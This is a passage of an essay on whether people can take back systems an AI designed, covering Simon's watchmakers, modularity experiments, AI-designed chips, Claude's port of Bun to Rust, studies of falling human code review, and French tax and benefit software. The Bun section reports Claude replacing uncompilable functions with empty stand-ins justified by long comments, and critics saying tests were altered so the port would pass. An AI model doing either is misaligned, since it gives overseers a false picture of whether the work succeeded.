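In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) illustrated the advantage of building in modules with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have 1,000 parts each, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch, so when he answers a call he loses only his work on the group he is assembling.

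Suppose that each time a watchmaker adds a part, there is a chance p that the phone rings and he loses the current assembly. Let E(n) be the average number of steps he needs to put n parts together. He first has to get n − 1 parts together, then add one more, and with probability p he is back at the beginning:

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p × E(n)

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

E(n) = (1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1) / p

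Tempus has to complete one assembly of 1,000 parts, while Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten: a hundred small groups, ten larger ones and the finished watch.

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 2,316,000 | about 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,720 | about 1,116 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,110 |

When one step in a hundred is interrupted, Hora is almost 2,000 times faster than Tempus. Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000 because he effectively counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts, when most succeed and take ten. When one step in a million is interrupted, Hora is slower, because he still has to join the groups together and Tempus almost never has to start again. The two methods are equally fast at about one interruption in 5,000 steps.

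If an interruption stands for anything that makes a designer lose track of the work, such as tiredness or a poor memory, people are in the top row and a superintelligent steward may be in the bottom row. In that case, the habit that makes human engineering possible would waste a little of the steward's time.

But the steward's advantage depends on the number of parts. With a million parts and the same one-in-a-million chance of interruption, Tempus needs about 1.72 million steps and Hora about 1.11 million. A designer that builds each design as a single piece has to become more reliable as its designs grow, and a city's grid has far more than a thousand parts.

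The story also ends when the watch is finished, but most of what a handback involves comes later. Suppose a part breaks after a year, and opening one of Tempus's watches makes it fall apart. He has to put 1,000 parts back together. Hora has to reassemble only one small group, the larger group it belongs to, and the top level of the watch, which takes 30 steps. The first repair therefore saves far more than the 110 extra steps Hora spent building in groups. The difference might not matter to an AI steward that could do 1,000 steps in a moment, but it would matter to the people who took over from it.

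Simon also describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicked at the right setting. Engineers get similar feedback when they can test each part of a system separately. Feedback on partial progress helps a non-human designer too. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when his scoring checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not count.

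Later changes are easiest in what Simon called a nearly decomposable system, where the links within each part are strong and the links between parts are weak. He gave the example of a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach about the same temperature within a few hours, while the rooms take days to even out, so after those first hours one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. An engineer can likewise change one part of such a system and treat the rest as a few averages. Simon suspected that complex systems without this structure may largely "escape our observation and our understanding". He left open whether people understand the world because it has this structure or only notice the parts of it that do.

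### Charging for connections

If a steward has little reason to build in modules, a mandate could give it one by penalizing links. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) reports an experiment of this kind, although its purpose was to explain why brains and other biological networks are modular.

They evolved small simulated networks with eight inputs, like an eye with eight pixels. Each network had to detect whether a certain kind of pattern appeared on both the left and the right half of the eye. In one set of fifty runs, the algorithm selected networks only for correct answers. In another fifty, it also favoured networks with less wiring, though this pressure was weak and applied only a quarter of the time.

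After 25,000 generations, the networks evolved with a penalty for wiring scored 0.42 on a standard measure of modularity, and the others scored 0.18. The measure compares the number of links inside clusters with the number expected by chance. In 56% of the runs with the penalty, the network had put the left and right inputs into separate modules, which never happened without the penalty. The median penalized network did the task perfectly, while the median network without the penalty was right 98% of the time. Clune and colleagues then changed the task so that a pattern on either side was enough. Networks that had evolved with the penalty typically adapted in 3 generations, and the others took 65.

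This is direct evidence that a complexity limit can work. A mild penalty on wiring was enough to produce modules without reducing performance, even though nothing in the algorithm specified that it should build modules or where it should divide the problem.

A superintelligence might not get the same performance benefit from a penalty on connections. The penalty improved performance probably because smaller networks have fewer settings to adjust, which made a good solution easier for a simple algorithm to find. Clune and colleagues also mapped the best network at each level of modularity and connection cost, and they found perfect ones almost everywhere, including among non-modular designs with high connection costs. A better search could presumably have found those without the penalty. The researchers also accept the common view that the best possible non-modular design usually beats the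 best modular one. So a penalty that helped a simple algorithm might slightly worsen a superintelligence's designs. The faster adaptation seems more likely to carry over, and it is the benefit that matters most to people who have to change a system they did not design.

A modular network can still be hard to understand, because the workings of each module may be unclear, and nobody asked engineers to explain these networks. The task also divided neatly into two halves. On a task that required all eight inputs at once, the penalty on connections still increased modularity, but by less. An AI running a system could also obey a limit on the number of connections by sending far more complicated messages along each one, so a mandate would need to restrict the messages as well.

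Still, the result seems to hold beyond one toy problem. Another research group found the same effect when it optimised the layout of computer chips. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that penalising connections also led networks to arrange their modules in levels, much like Hora's groups within groups. Without the penalty, the networks did not do this even when the task itself had levels.

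### Radio chips that look random

Engineers now use algorithms to design parts of real radio equipment. Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton published a method for this in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, the AI took hours to produce designs that would have taken people weeks, and the chips were more efficient. The lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, said the structures looked randomly shaped. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," he says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. This is an expert's impression rather than a measurement of how well engineers can understand the designs.

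*Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) describes how to design a combiner, the part that joins the outputs of two amplifying transistors. The designers divide a flat area into a grid of 15 by 15 squares, each either metal or bare. This allows 2²²⁵ layouts, a number with 68 digits, so nobody can try them all, and fully simulating even one is slow. The designers train a neural network on about 75,000 simulated circuits, expanded to 600,000 examples, until it can predict a layout's electrical behaviour in under a millisecond. A genetic algorithm, similar to the one Thompson used, then evolves layouts until the predictions meet the specification.

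An engineer looking at the result could not say why a particular square is metal, but she can test whether the part works. It has only a few terminals, so she can measure how much signal passes between them at each frequency and compare this with her own specification. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) describes an amplifier that was built with a pixelated combiner and gives its measured output. People can also look inside such parts to some extent. *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026) combines the design of a pixelated filter with measurements of its electric fields.

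These checks are necessary because the neural network was trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts and may be wrong about an unusual one. Like Thompson's oscilloscope readings, however, they reveal little about untested conditions, such as how an amplifier measured when new and at room temperature will behave when it is old or hot.

These amplifiers are much less of a problem for a handback than the city's grid would be. The unreadable pattern is confined to one part of a circuit whose general plan a human engineer, William Doherty, devised in 1936. If the pattern failed and nobody could fix it, an engineer could replace it with a conventional combiner, though the amplifier would probably be bulkier or less efficient. So it may be acceptable for a steward to build things that no one understands, provided people can specify what each one does, test it, and have something else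 do the same job.

That condition could become harder to meet as AI takes over more of the design. *Surrogate-Based EM Design of RF and Microwave Components*, an April 2026 review, found that engineers have mostly used machine-learning models in place of simulation to optimise components, above all antennas and filters. But *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on generating radio circuits, cites newer work by Sengupta in which AI synthesises whole amplifiers for frequencies from 30 to 120 GHz. Sengupta also leads a $10 million project by government and industry to automate more of the work, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025). If an algorithm chooses a circuit's parts as well as designing them, engineers may no longer know what each part is supposed to do.

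### A processor that people designed

People can also fail to understand a circuit that other people designed, even when they have its complete wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A team of enthusiasts had stripped the casing off a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon and worked out every connection among its 3,510 transistors. Their map was accurate enough for a simulation of the chip to run old video games. Jonas and Kording tested whether the methods neuroscientists use on brains would reveal how the simulated chip worked.

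First the researchers removed one transistor at a time from the chip and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only some of the games. These transistors do small general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game happens to need and another doesn't, but a careless researcher might have concluded that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong. Other methods were also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of the whole chip did pick out its clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but this did little to explain how the chip computes.

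Computing students learn how such a processor works as undergraduates. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. This explanation hardly involves transistors. It relies on concepts such as "register", "instruction" and "adder", which don't appear in a wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording say that a researcher might be able to find the adder by looking for one, but only with a good grasp of how the chip represents numbers in binary.

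The head of electricity could be in the same position with a perfect map of the steward's grid. A list of what each part is for might be most of what she needed if the steward had built the grid from ideas that engineers already use. But if the steward had invented its own ideas, she would have to learn them first, and no amount of measurement would be a good substitute. This fits Naur's experience with the compiler, where the second team had the code and the notes but lacked the understanding that connected them.

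The experiment was harder than it had to be, though, because Jonas and Kording used standard tools from another field and watched the chip only while it started three games. They point out that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Thompson and Layzell made more progress with a much stranger circuit, partly because it was small, but also because they chose their own inputs and built instruments to test particular guesses. Engineers taking over a grid could test a section in the same way if they could safely isolate it. Programs written by AI might be easier to take over, since programming languages already include many of the concepts that Jonas and Kording's wiring diagram lacked.

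## Software rewritten by AI faster than people can read it

Software written by AI should be easier to take over than an evolved circuit, because it consists of functions, types and files that any programmer knows how to look for. But an AI can produce it much faster than people can read it. In May 2026, one engineer had an AI rewrite a widely used program of more than half a million lines in 11 days.

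### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, in the language Zig. Zig programmers must write the instructions that release memory a program no longer needs, and many of Bun's crashes came from releasing memory too early or twice. Another language, Rust, rejects most such mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite it in Rust, and says the team would never have done it by hand.

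He used an unreleased model of Claude, Anthropic's AI. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, so he has an interest in the port's success, though outsiders can inspect the code.

The original was 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. A second document set out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he had Claude translate all 1,448. He ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically one copy did a task, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. The copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then the failing tests.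 The job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

The main check on correctness was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on either version of Bun. On one Linux system, they make about 1.39 million checks. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

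He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but someone may still have changed one. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics pointed to tests that someone had changed so that the Rust version would pass. Some changes would be harmless. For example, one test expected Bun to give up on a file nested 25,000 levels deep, and the Rust version failed the test because it read the file successfully. But somebody has to look at each change to know whether it is harmless.

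The copies of Claude that reviewed the code were told to assume the code was wrong, and they did not see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. They caught serious bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible. Still, 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) got past both the reviewers and the tests. The team has since fixed them all.

Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig always runs the code inside an "assert" statement, but Rust leaves its nearest equivalent, including the code inside it, out of the finished program. One of these Rust statements contained a step that Bun needed, so the step ran during development but not in the version that users would get. An engineer who knew the Zig code well could have read the Rust line without seeing anything wrong.

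### What the engineer read, and what he kept

Sumner did not read all of the new code. He read the two planning documents, monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, and compared a lot of the Rust with the original. Much of his own review was checking that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies.

When Sumner found a problem, he usually changed the instructions instead of the code. At one point, Claude was replacing functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. His rule was a small limit on complexity, and one that only asked for better documentation might have produced even longer comments.

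Sumner also asked for Rust that looked like a mechanical translation. Each Zig file has a Rust counterpart, and the architecture is the same, although Claude had to move some code to split the program into about 100 parts that compile separately. Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code can understand the Rust, and that his team finds the new code very similar to the old. The side-by-side samples he prints support this, but he chose them himself, so they may not be representative.

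A faithful translation also keeps whatever was confusing in the original. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, writes that Sumner's early work in the language was mediocre because he moved fast and took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve. If Kelley is right, some of what is hard to follow in the Rust version comes from Sumner's original code rather than Claude's translation.

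### How long it would take to read

Suppose a careful reader gets through 200 to 400 lines an hour, though the real rate would depend on how well the reader knew the program and how tricky the code was. The Rust version is longer than the original and had about 780,000 lines by July.

| | At 400 lines an hour | At 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Zig original, 535,496 lines | about 1,340 hours | about 2,680 hours |
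| Rust version, about 780,000 lines | about 1,950 hours | about 3,900 hours |

One person would need between one and two years to read the Rust at 40 hours a week, and few people can read code closely for that many hours a week. Keeping up with Claude at its fastest would have taken between 195 and 390 readers.

The three engineers who might have done the port by hand would have worked about 5,400 hours in total over a year. Reading the result would therefore take between a third and three quarters as much labour as writing it by hand. Requiring people to read every line before using the code would have used up a large part of the labour the AI saved, and a company in a hurry will be reluctant to spend that much time making sure people understand its code.

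Ten readers could finish in five to ten weeks, which is bearable for an important program, but each would know only a tenth of it. If they divided the files at random, the same person would have read both files in about one in ten pairs, so many faults in how two files work together would involve files read by different people. The team would do better to give each reader whole parts of the program, chosen so that most connections fall within one person's share. That works if the program has such parts, a property Simon called near-decomposability.

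Someone reading the code would have caught at least some of the regressions. The port reduced the number of long filenames that Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The cause was a single number, and the comment above it described it as a placeholder.

### After the merge

Anthropic began shipping the Rust version of Bun inside its programming tool, Claude Code, in June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked his copy and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been publicly released. Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed the change. Prisma, which makes database tools, had found that Bun's pool of database connections silently stopped working after a machine was paused and resumed. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled this perfectly.

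Sumner had announced the first stable release for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August, 109 days after the port began. The Bun team (2026) says the release fixed more than 2,900 issues, used less memory and started faster. A second release, on 4 September, fixed another 202 issues. These are the team's own counts, but they suggest that the program can still be changed.

It is less clear how many of the changes people make. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a critical post written shortly before the release, Piirainen counted 15,800 changes in one month from the project's AI bot and 790 from Sumner. He quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude". In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found 1,277 of the bot's proposals waiting for a decision on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day.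 This backlog is partly reassuring, since nobody has to understand the code until it is accepted. But the maintainers will be tempted to clear it by letting the AI approve its own work.

### When the builder is an AI

Naur thought that code and documents cannot replace the people who built a program, because changing it well requires noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. People notice such resemblances the way they recognise faces, tunes or the taste of a wine, and Naur thought that no one could write down criteria for doing so. Barn and Clark trace his idea of a theory to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do the thing in question and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

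The copies of Claude that ported Bun worked in separate sessions, and what one copy learned reached the others only through the code, the planning documents and their instructions. By Naur's standard, the team broke up many times during those 11 days, even though an AI still in service can answer questions about its code at any hour and won't retire or change jobs.

The port succeeded anyway, which is evidence against the strictest form of Naur's claim. New copies of Claude repeatedly learned a program from its text and made changes that worked. The port is weaker evidence about people, who can't reread a hundred files before each change. Naur could also reply that the compiler in his story took about ten years to lose its structure, whereas the Rust version of Bun is a few months old and its human designer was there throughout to say what the structure should be.

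The copy of Claude that wrote a line of code is gone by the time an engineer asks why the line is there, so a later copy has to infer the reason from the code. Its answer may well be right, and engineers can often test it. If Claude says that a check prevents two parts of the program from writing to the same file, an engineer can remove the check and see what breaks. This is slow, but the engineer learns by making changes and seeing their effects, which builds the kind of understanding that Naur thought documents could not supply.

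If Anthropic withdrew Claude tomorrow, Bun's team could no longer ask it questions, but they would be in a fairly good position. They know the design because it is their own, they have the tests, and they could fall back on the last Zig version. Users who lost patience could move many of their programs to Node.js, an older program that does much the same job and whose tests Bun uses to measure its compatibility. A city that had dismissed its AI steward might have none of these things, particularly if the steward had designed the city's systems from scratch.

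The team's position will get worse if the bot keeps making 20 changes for every one Sumner makes. Even if each change is easy to follow and the tests all pass, after some years the design would no longer be one that a person had worked out.

### Do people struggle with code that AI helped to write?

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that resembles, on a small scale, humans taking back code from an AI. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new developers each had to extend a randomly assigned piece of that code without AI.

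In the first phase, developers with an AI assistant finished in 30.7% less time at the median. The second group, who inherited the code, took about as long whether or not AI had helped to write it, and the quality of their own work did not differ significantly either.

This is good evidence about code that a person writes with an AI's help, but weaker evidence about a port like Bun's. The experiment took place in late 2024, before AI agents that carry out whole tasks alone became common. Every piece of code still had a human author who decided how the feature should work. The task was also a single extension to one application, so the experiment would not show whether a program becomes harder to change over years.

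*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a real company that covers a longer period and more autonomous tools. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. They measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the main program. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise would probably have happened anyway. After comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers estimate that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.46.

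By the end of the study, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. The share of reverts, which are changes that cancel an earlier one, fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. But the follow-up check covered only two weeks, and a program can lose its structure over years without anyone reverting a change. He et al. acknowledge that their measures do not capture maintainability.

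Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of the company's pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The company was also handling 3.1 times as many pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human reviewer. By April 2026 there were 310, of which about 99 had no human reviewer. People commented on more changes than before, about 65 compared with 39, but the number of changes that no person had reviewed grew about ninefold. Colleagues also learn how a program works by reviewing changes to it, so when more changes go unreviewed, fewer people are ready to take it over.

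AI helped less with old code. Adopting it raised a developer's output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain could have been chance. The newer code also uses more modern technology, so age may not be the reason, but the result is what one would expect if AI, like people, works less well on programs whose original designers have left.

Public projects show a similar drop in human review, though AI may not account for all of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for who contributed them. Among contributors the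 paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. AI agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so part of this group's low rate has some other cause. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without any explicit review. Two thirds of these joint pull requests came from people who did not own the code they were changing, and these passed faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members.

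None of these studies of review measures whether people could maintain the code later. Some of the newer research that He and colleagues summarise comes closer, showing that code written by agents is rewritten more often, that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of their own programs, and that the extra output leaves maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. Together with the experiment by Borg and colleagues, this suggests that the danger comes more from too few people having read AI-written code than from the code being hard to read.

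### Too much to read, or too hard to understand

A system's size and how hard it is to understand are separate problems. Two researchers never fully explained how Thompson's tone detector worked, although it needed only 32 cells. Bun's team says it can follow Bun's code, which is about 780,000 lines long.

The amount of code is the easier problem when people take a system back, because more readers and more time both help. Maintainers can also change a program without reading all of it if it has clear parts and good tests. Once people have removed the AI, it stops writing code, so the amount they have to read no longer grows. The old program can usually keep running while they learn. The exception is an urgent fault, such as a security hole that attackers already know about, because a team can't spend ten weeks reading before fixing it.

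A large volume of AI-written code can become illegible if the AI keeps reorganising it after people have learned their way around it. Sumner plans to move Bun gradually towards the style Rust programmers prefer. This should make the code easier for newcomers to read, but it will also remove the resemblance to the Zig code that helps his team navigate it today. The team can keep up if the changes come slowly enough. Ten engineers who each read for ten hours a week could follow 20,000 to 40,000 changed lines a week. During the port, Claude produced that much finished code every 7 to 14 hours on average.

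## The French tax code and laws drafted by AI

While Claude was porting Bun, the program's designer could explain what the code was supposed to do. Outsiders who wanted to understand France's income tax software started with much less information. The tax authority, the DGFiP, designed that software in 1990 around its own programming language, M, which nobody else uses. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) describe how they recovered it.

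### Recovering the income tax

The French tax code is about 3,500 pages long, and the tax authority's programmers have written the part on income tax as some 90,000 lines of M. In 1995 they needed calculations that involved returns from several years. Nobody at the authority had the expertise to extend M, so they wrote the extra steps in C, a common programming language, and kept adding to them. They have updated both the M and the C code every year as the law changed.

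After many freedom-of-information requests, the authority published most of the M rules. It kept the C code secret because it feared that attackers could exploit weaknesses in it. Without that code, people could read nearly every rule but could not work out anyone's tax.

A single rule in M, such as one that gives a larger tax break to households with three or more children, is easy enough to read. The difficulty was in details such as blank boxes. If a taxpayer leaves a box empty, M gives it the value "undefined". Adding a number to an undefined value treats the blank as zero, but multiplying it by a number gives undefined. Programmers therefore added zero to many values to turn blanks into zeros. Someone tidying the code might delete these additions as pointless, just as an engineer might have removed the disconnected cells from Thompson's circuit. M also rounds numbers in its own way,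 so 10.49996 becomes 11.

Merigoux and colleagues needed more than a year to work all this out. They typed invented households into the authority's simplified online calculator and corrected their account of M whenever the answers differed. This made them credible enough that the authority let them read its compiler's source code in its offices, provided they took nothing away. They learned there what the secret C code did and how M rounds numbers. They also had a collaborator at the authority, Christophe Gaie, who had written an earlier account of M with Merigoux and Monat, *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts*.

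The researchers then wrote a new compiler, Mlang, and a small companion language to replace the C code. Mlang can also extract the part of the calculation that a particular question needs. The whole income tax calculation takes about 130,000 basic instructions, even after Mlang has removed the redundant ones. Working out a couple's tax from only their marital status and salaries takes 553, which a programmer could read in an afternoon. An engineer could not cut a power grid down like this, because a household's voltage depends on what its neighbours switch on, whereas its tax does not depend on what they earn.

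The researchers checked Mlang against test cases that the authority's lawyers write by hand every year, and it passed all 476 usable ones. But these cases covered a limited range of households, and the authority had not shared its tests for tax that it adjusts after an audit. So the researchers used a program to generate about 30,000 new households, which they reduced to 275. These tested parts of the calculation that the lawyers' cases had not, and they exposed a few bugs in Mlang.

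The lawyers' cases check Mlang against the lawyers' own reading of the tax code, but only for the households they describe. No lawyer had worked out the right answer for the generated households, so those could show only that Mlang matched the old system. If the old program has misapplied an article for twenty years in a situation that no lawyer thought to test, Mlang probably does too. Matching the old system is arguably what a handover needs, since taxpayers would be alarmed if their bills changed because the authority had changed its compiler. But this means people can recover a system without finding out whether it was right in every case. The authority formally approved the replacement, and the researchers expected every French return to go through Mlang within a few years.

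### Why it worked

The old system kept running throughout, which probably helped more than anything else. The researchers could test each guess against it without delaying anyone's taxes. The city would have the same advantage if the AI's systems stayed in service during the handover.

The authority also still had a handful of people who maintained M, and its lawyers had written down the correct results for hundreds of households. The tax code itself supplied the concepts used in the program, so anyone who has read the law can understand a variable for the number of children in a household. Jonas and Kording had a complete map of a processor but no such names for its parts.

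The written law alone would not have been enough. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes an attempt to rebuild the calculation of French housing benefit without access to the official source code. The researchers interviewed the ministry officials who write the rules and found that programmers had made many small choices, such as simplifying a rule, that nobody had noticed. They also found that errors in the published legal texts were common. No one had an overview of the whole field, so nobody held the complete theory of the system, in Naur's sense, even though people had built it.

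France has also failed at this kind of work. Pay for its armed forces involves 174 bonuses and supplements, and after three attempts to modernise the software, the state had to scrap it. Some military families received a paycheck of 3 cents, and others learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) blame a complete disconnect between the military's rules and the contractors who programmed them. This happened even though people had written all of the rules and the state could consult the rules at any time. The income tax is therefore a single success, which is weak evidence of how often such recoveries succeed.

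### Putting each clause beside its code

In that paper, Merigoux and colleagues propose a programming language, also called Catala. At French agencies, lawyers normally write a specification of the law in ordinary French, and programmers write the software from it, often without looking at the statute. When the specification is ambiguous, the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. In Catala, the text of each clause is in the same file as its code, and a lawyer and a programmer go through the two together. Lawyers are not expected to write code, only to check that it matches the law.

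This is hard because statutes and programs order rules differently. Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code lets people who sell their home keep the profit free of tax. A later clause limits this to $250,000. Another raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and another withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it for a different sale in the previous two years. Programmers usually handle the special cases first and the general rule last, so the code for one clause can end up scattered across the program. Catala lets a later clause override an earlier one, so the code can follow the order of the statute, and programmers know where to make changes when parliament amends a clause.

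Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to write out all the rules for French family benefits, which span 27 articles of law and various executive orders. In tests, their results matched those of the official online calculator. But when they read the calculator's source code, they found that it applied an income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, whom the law exempts. They could find the error because the code was short enough to read against the law. The calculator's developers then corrected it.

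People can also read such code and miss an error. The researchers gave 18 French law students, none of whom had ever programmed, part of Section 121 in Catala with one comparison reversed. After a short lesson and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Two of the seven had spotted the error, and the other five were ready to vouch for a program that was wrong. The researchers found the results very encouraging after two hours of training. Lawyers who knew American tax law would presumably do better.

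The method is also slow. Lawyers and programmers needed four two-hour sessions to cover about 15% of Section 121. At that rate, the whole section would take about 53 hours, and a team working 1,500 hours a year could cover about 28 sections of similar difficulty. This probably overstates the effort, because a lawyer on the project considered Section 121 one of the hardest in the tax code and its remaining clauses are simpler. Merigoux and colleagues thought a small team could cover the entire US tax code in a few years.

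Adoption has also been slow. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *The "Catala" project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026), the project had completed two proofs of concept by March 2026, one with the tax authority and one with the family benefits fund. The French state's software catalogue, code.gouv.fr, shows that developers were still working on the language in May.

No law obliges French agencies to use Catala, but its method could easily become a legibility requirement. A mandate could forbid the steward to apply any law through software until a lawyer and a programmer had checked each clause against its code. The steward could then work only as fast as people can check, but the delay might be worth it. The requirement would not keep the law short, because a steward could comply and still produce a million clauses, each with matching code. Merigoux and colleagues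 do not expect law to become much simpler, because political compromise depends on fine distinctions.

### Who has to understand a law?

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules people cannot understand fail as law. He told a story about a king called Rex who tries to reform his country's legal system and fails in eight ways. One is publishing a code in which neither citizens nor trained lawyers can understand a single sentence. Another is changing the rules so often that nobody can plan around them. Fuller thought that law works by giving people rules to guide their own conduct, so a government that punishes people under rules they could not have understood is using force on them rather than governing them by law.

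H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that Fuller had only listed conditions for making law effective, and that one could write a similar list for poisoning. His objection is about whether those conditions have anything to do with morality. The city needs its law to be effective, so the conditions matter to it even if Hart is right.

The residents could better answer Fuller by saying that they never had to read the AI's code, because the AI could tell each of them what the code required. Most people already rely on others to apply the law for them. The French tax authority fills in most of a taxpayer's form, and people with complicated divorces hire lawyers. Fuller accepted that few people read the law. He thought laws were worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred looked them up, because everyone else tends to copy people who are better informed.

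So the city needs enough people who can apply the code without its author, and how much they need to understand depends on their job. An official who grants benefits needs the right answer in ordinary cases, which software can supply. Judges need to understand more because they hear disputes about what a rule means. They also depend on the lawyers for each side to interpret the rule independently. If both lawyers rely on the same AI assistant, the judge may hear the same interpretation from each. The people who draft amendments probably need to understand the most, because they have to know what else a change will affect.

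Law drafted by an AI should be easier for humans to take back than a power grid. Judges regularly apply statutes whose drafters died long ago, and if a country's highest court misunderstands a statute, its reading becomes the law, whereas an engineer who misunderstands a grid will find that her repair fails. Judges could therefore take over a code that they only partly understood and settle its meaning case by case. However, courts could settle only so many cases a year, and people who had arranged their affairs around the AI's reading would sometimes lose out.

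### Length and cross-references

Settling a law's meaning case by case works less well when its clauses depend heavily on one another, because a ruling on one clause can disturb many others. Human legislatures have been adding such connections for decades. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) maps the federal statutes of the United States and Germany as networks of provisions linked by cross-references. Between 1994 and 2018, the length of the statutes and the number of cross-references grew considerably in both countries. The main cause was the growth of the welfare state and the taxes that pay for it. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) extends the analysis to regulations, the rules that government agencies write under statutes. Regulations increasingly dominate American federal law, while German law still consists mainly of statutes.

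Cross-references can add far more work than length does. Suppose a lawyer has to read a section, then every section it refers to, then every section those refer to, and so on for five steps. If each section refers to two others that she has not yet read, she has to read 63 sections. If each refers to four, she has to read 1,365. Doubling the references therefore multiplies her reading by more than 20, whereas doubling the length of every section would only double it. The true effect is smaller, because real references overlap and an experienced lawyer knows which ones to skip. Still, a complexity limit for law would probably do more good by restricting cross-references than by restricting pages, much as Clune and colleagues got modular networks by penalising wiring.

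This growth is the baseline for judging an AI's laws. Lawyers cope with it by specialising, and no lawyer today has read all the law that applies to her. The code in the imaginary city is too long for anyone to read, but that alone doesn't make it worse than existing law. It would be worse if a specialist could no longer understand any part of it without the rest.

### Laws that AI already drafts

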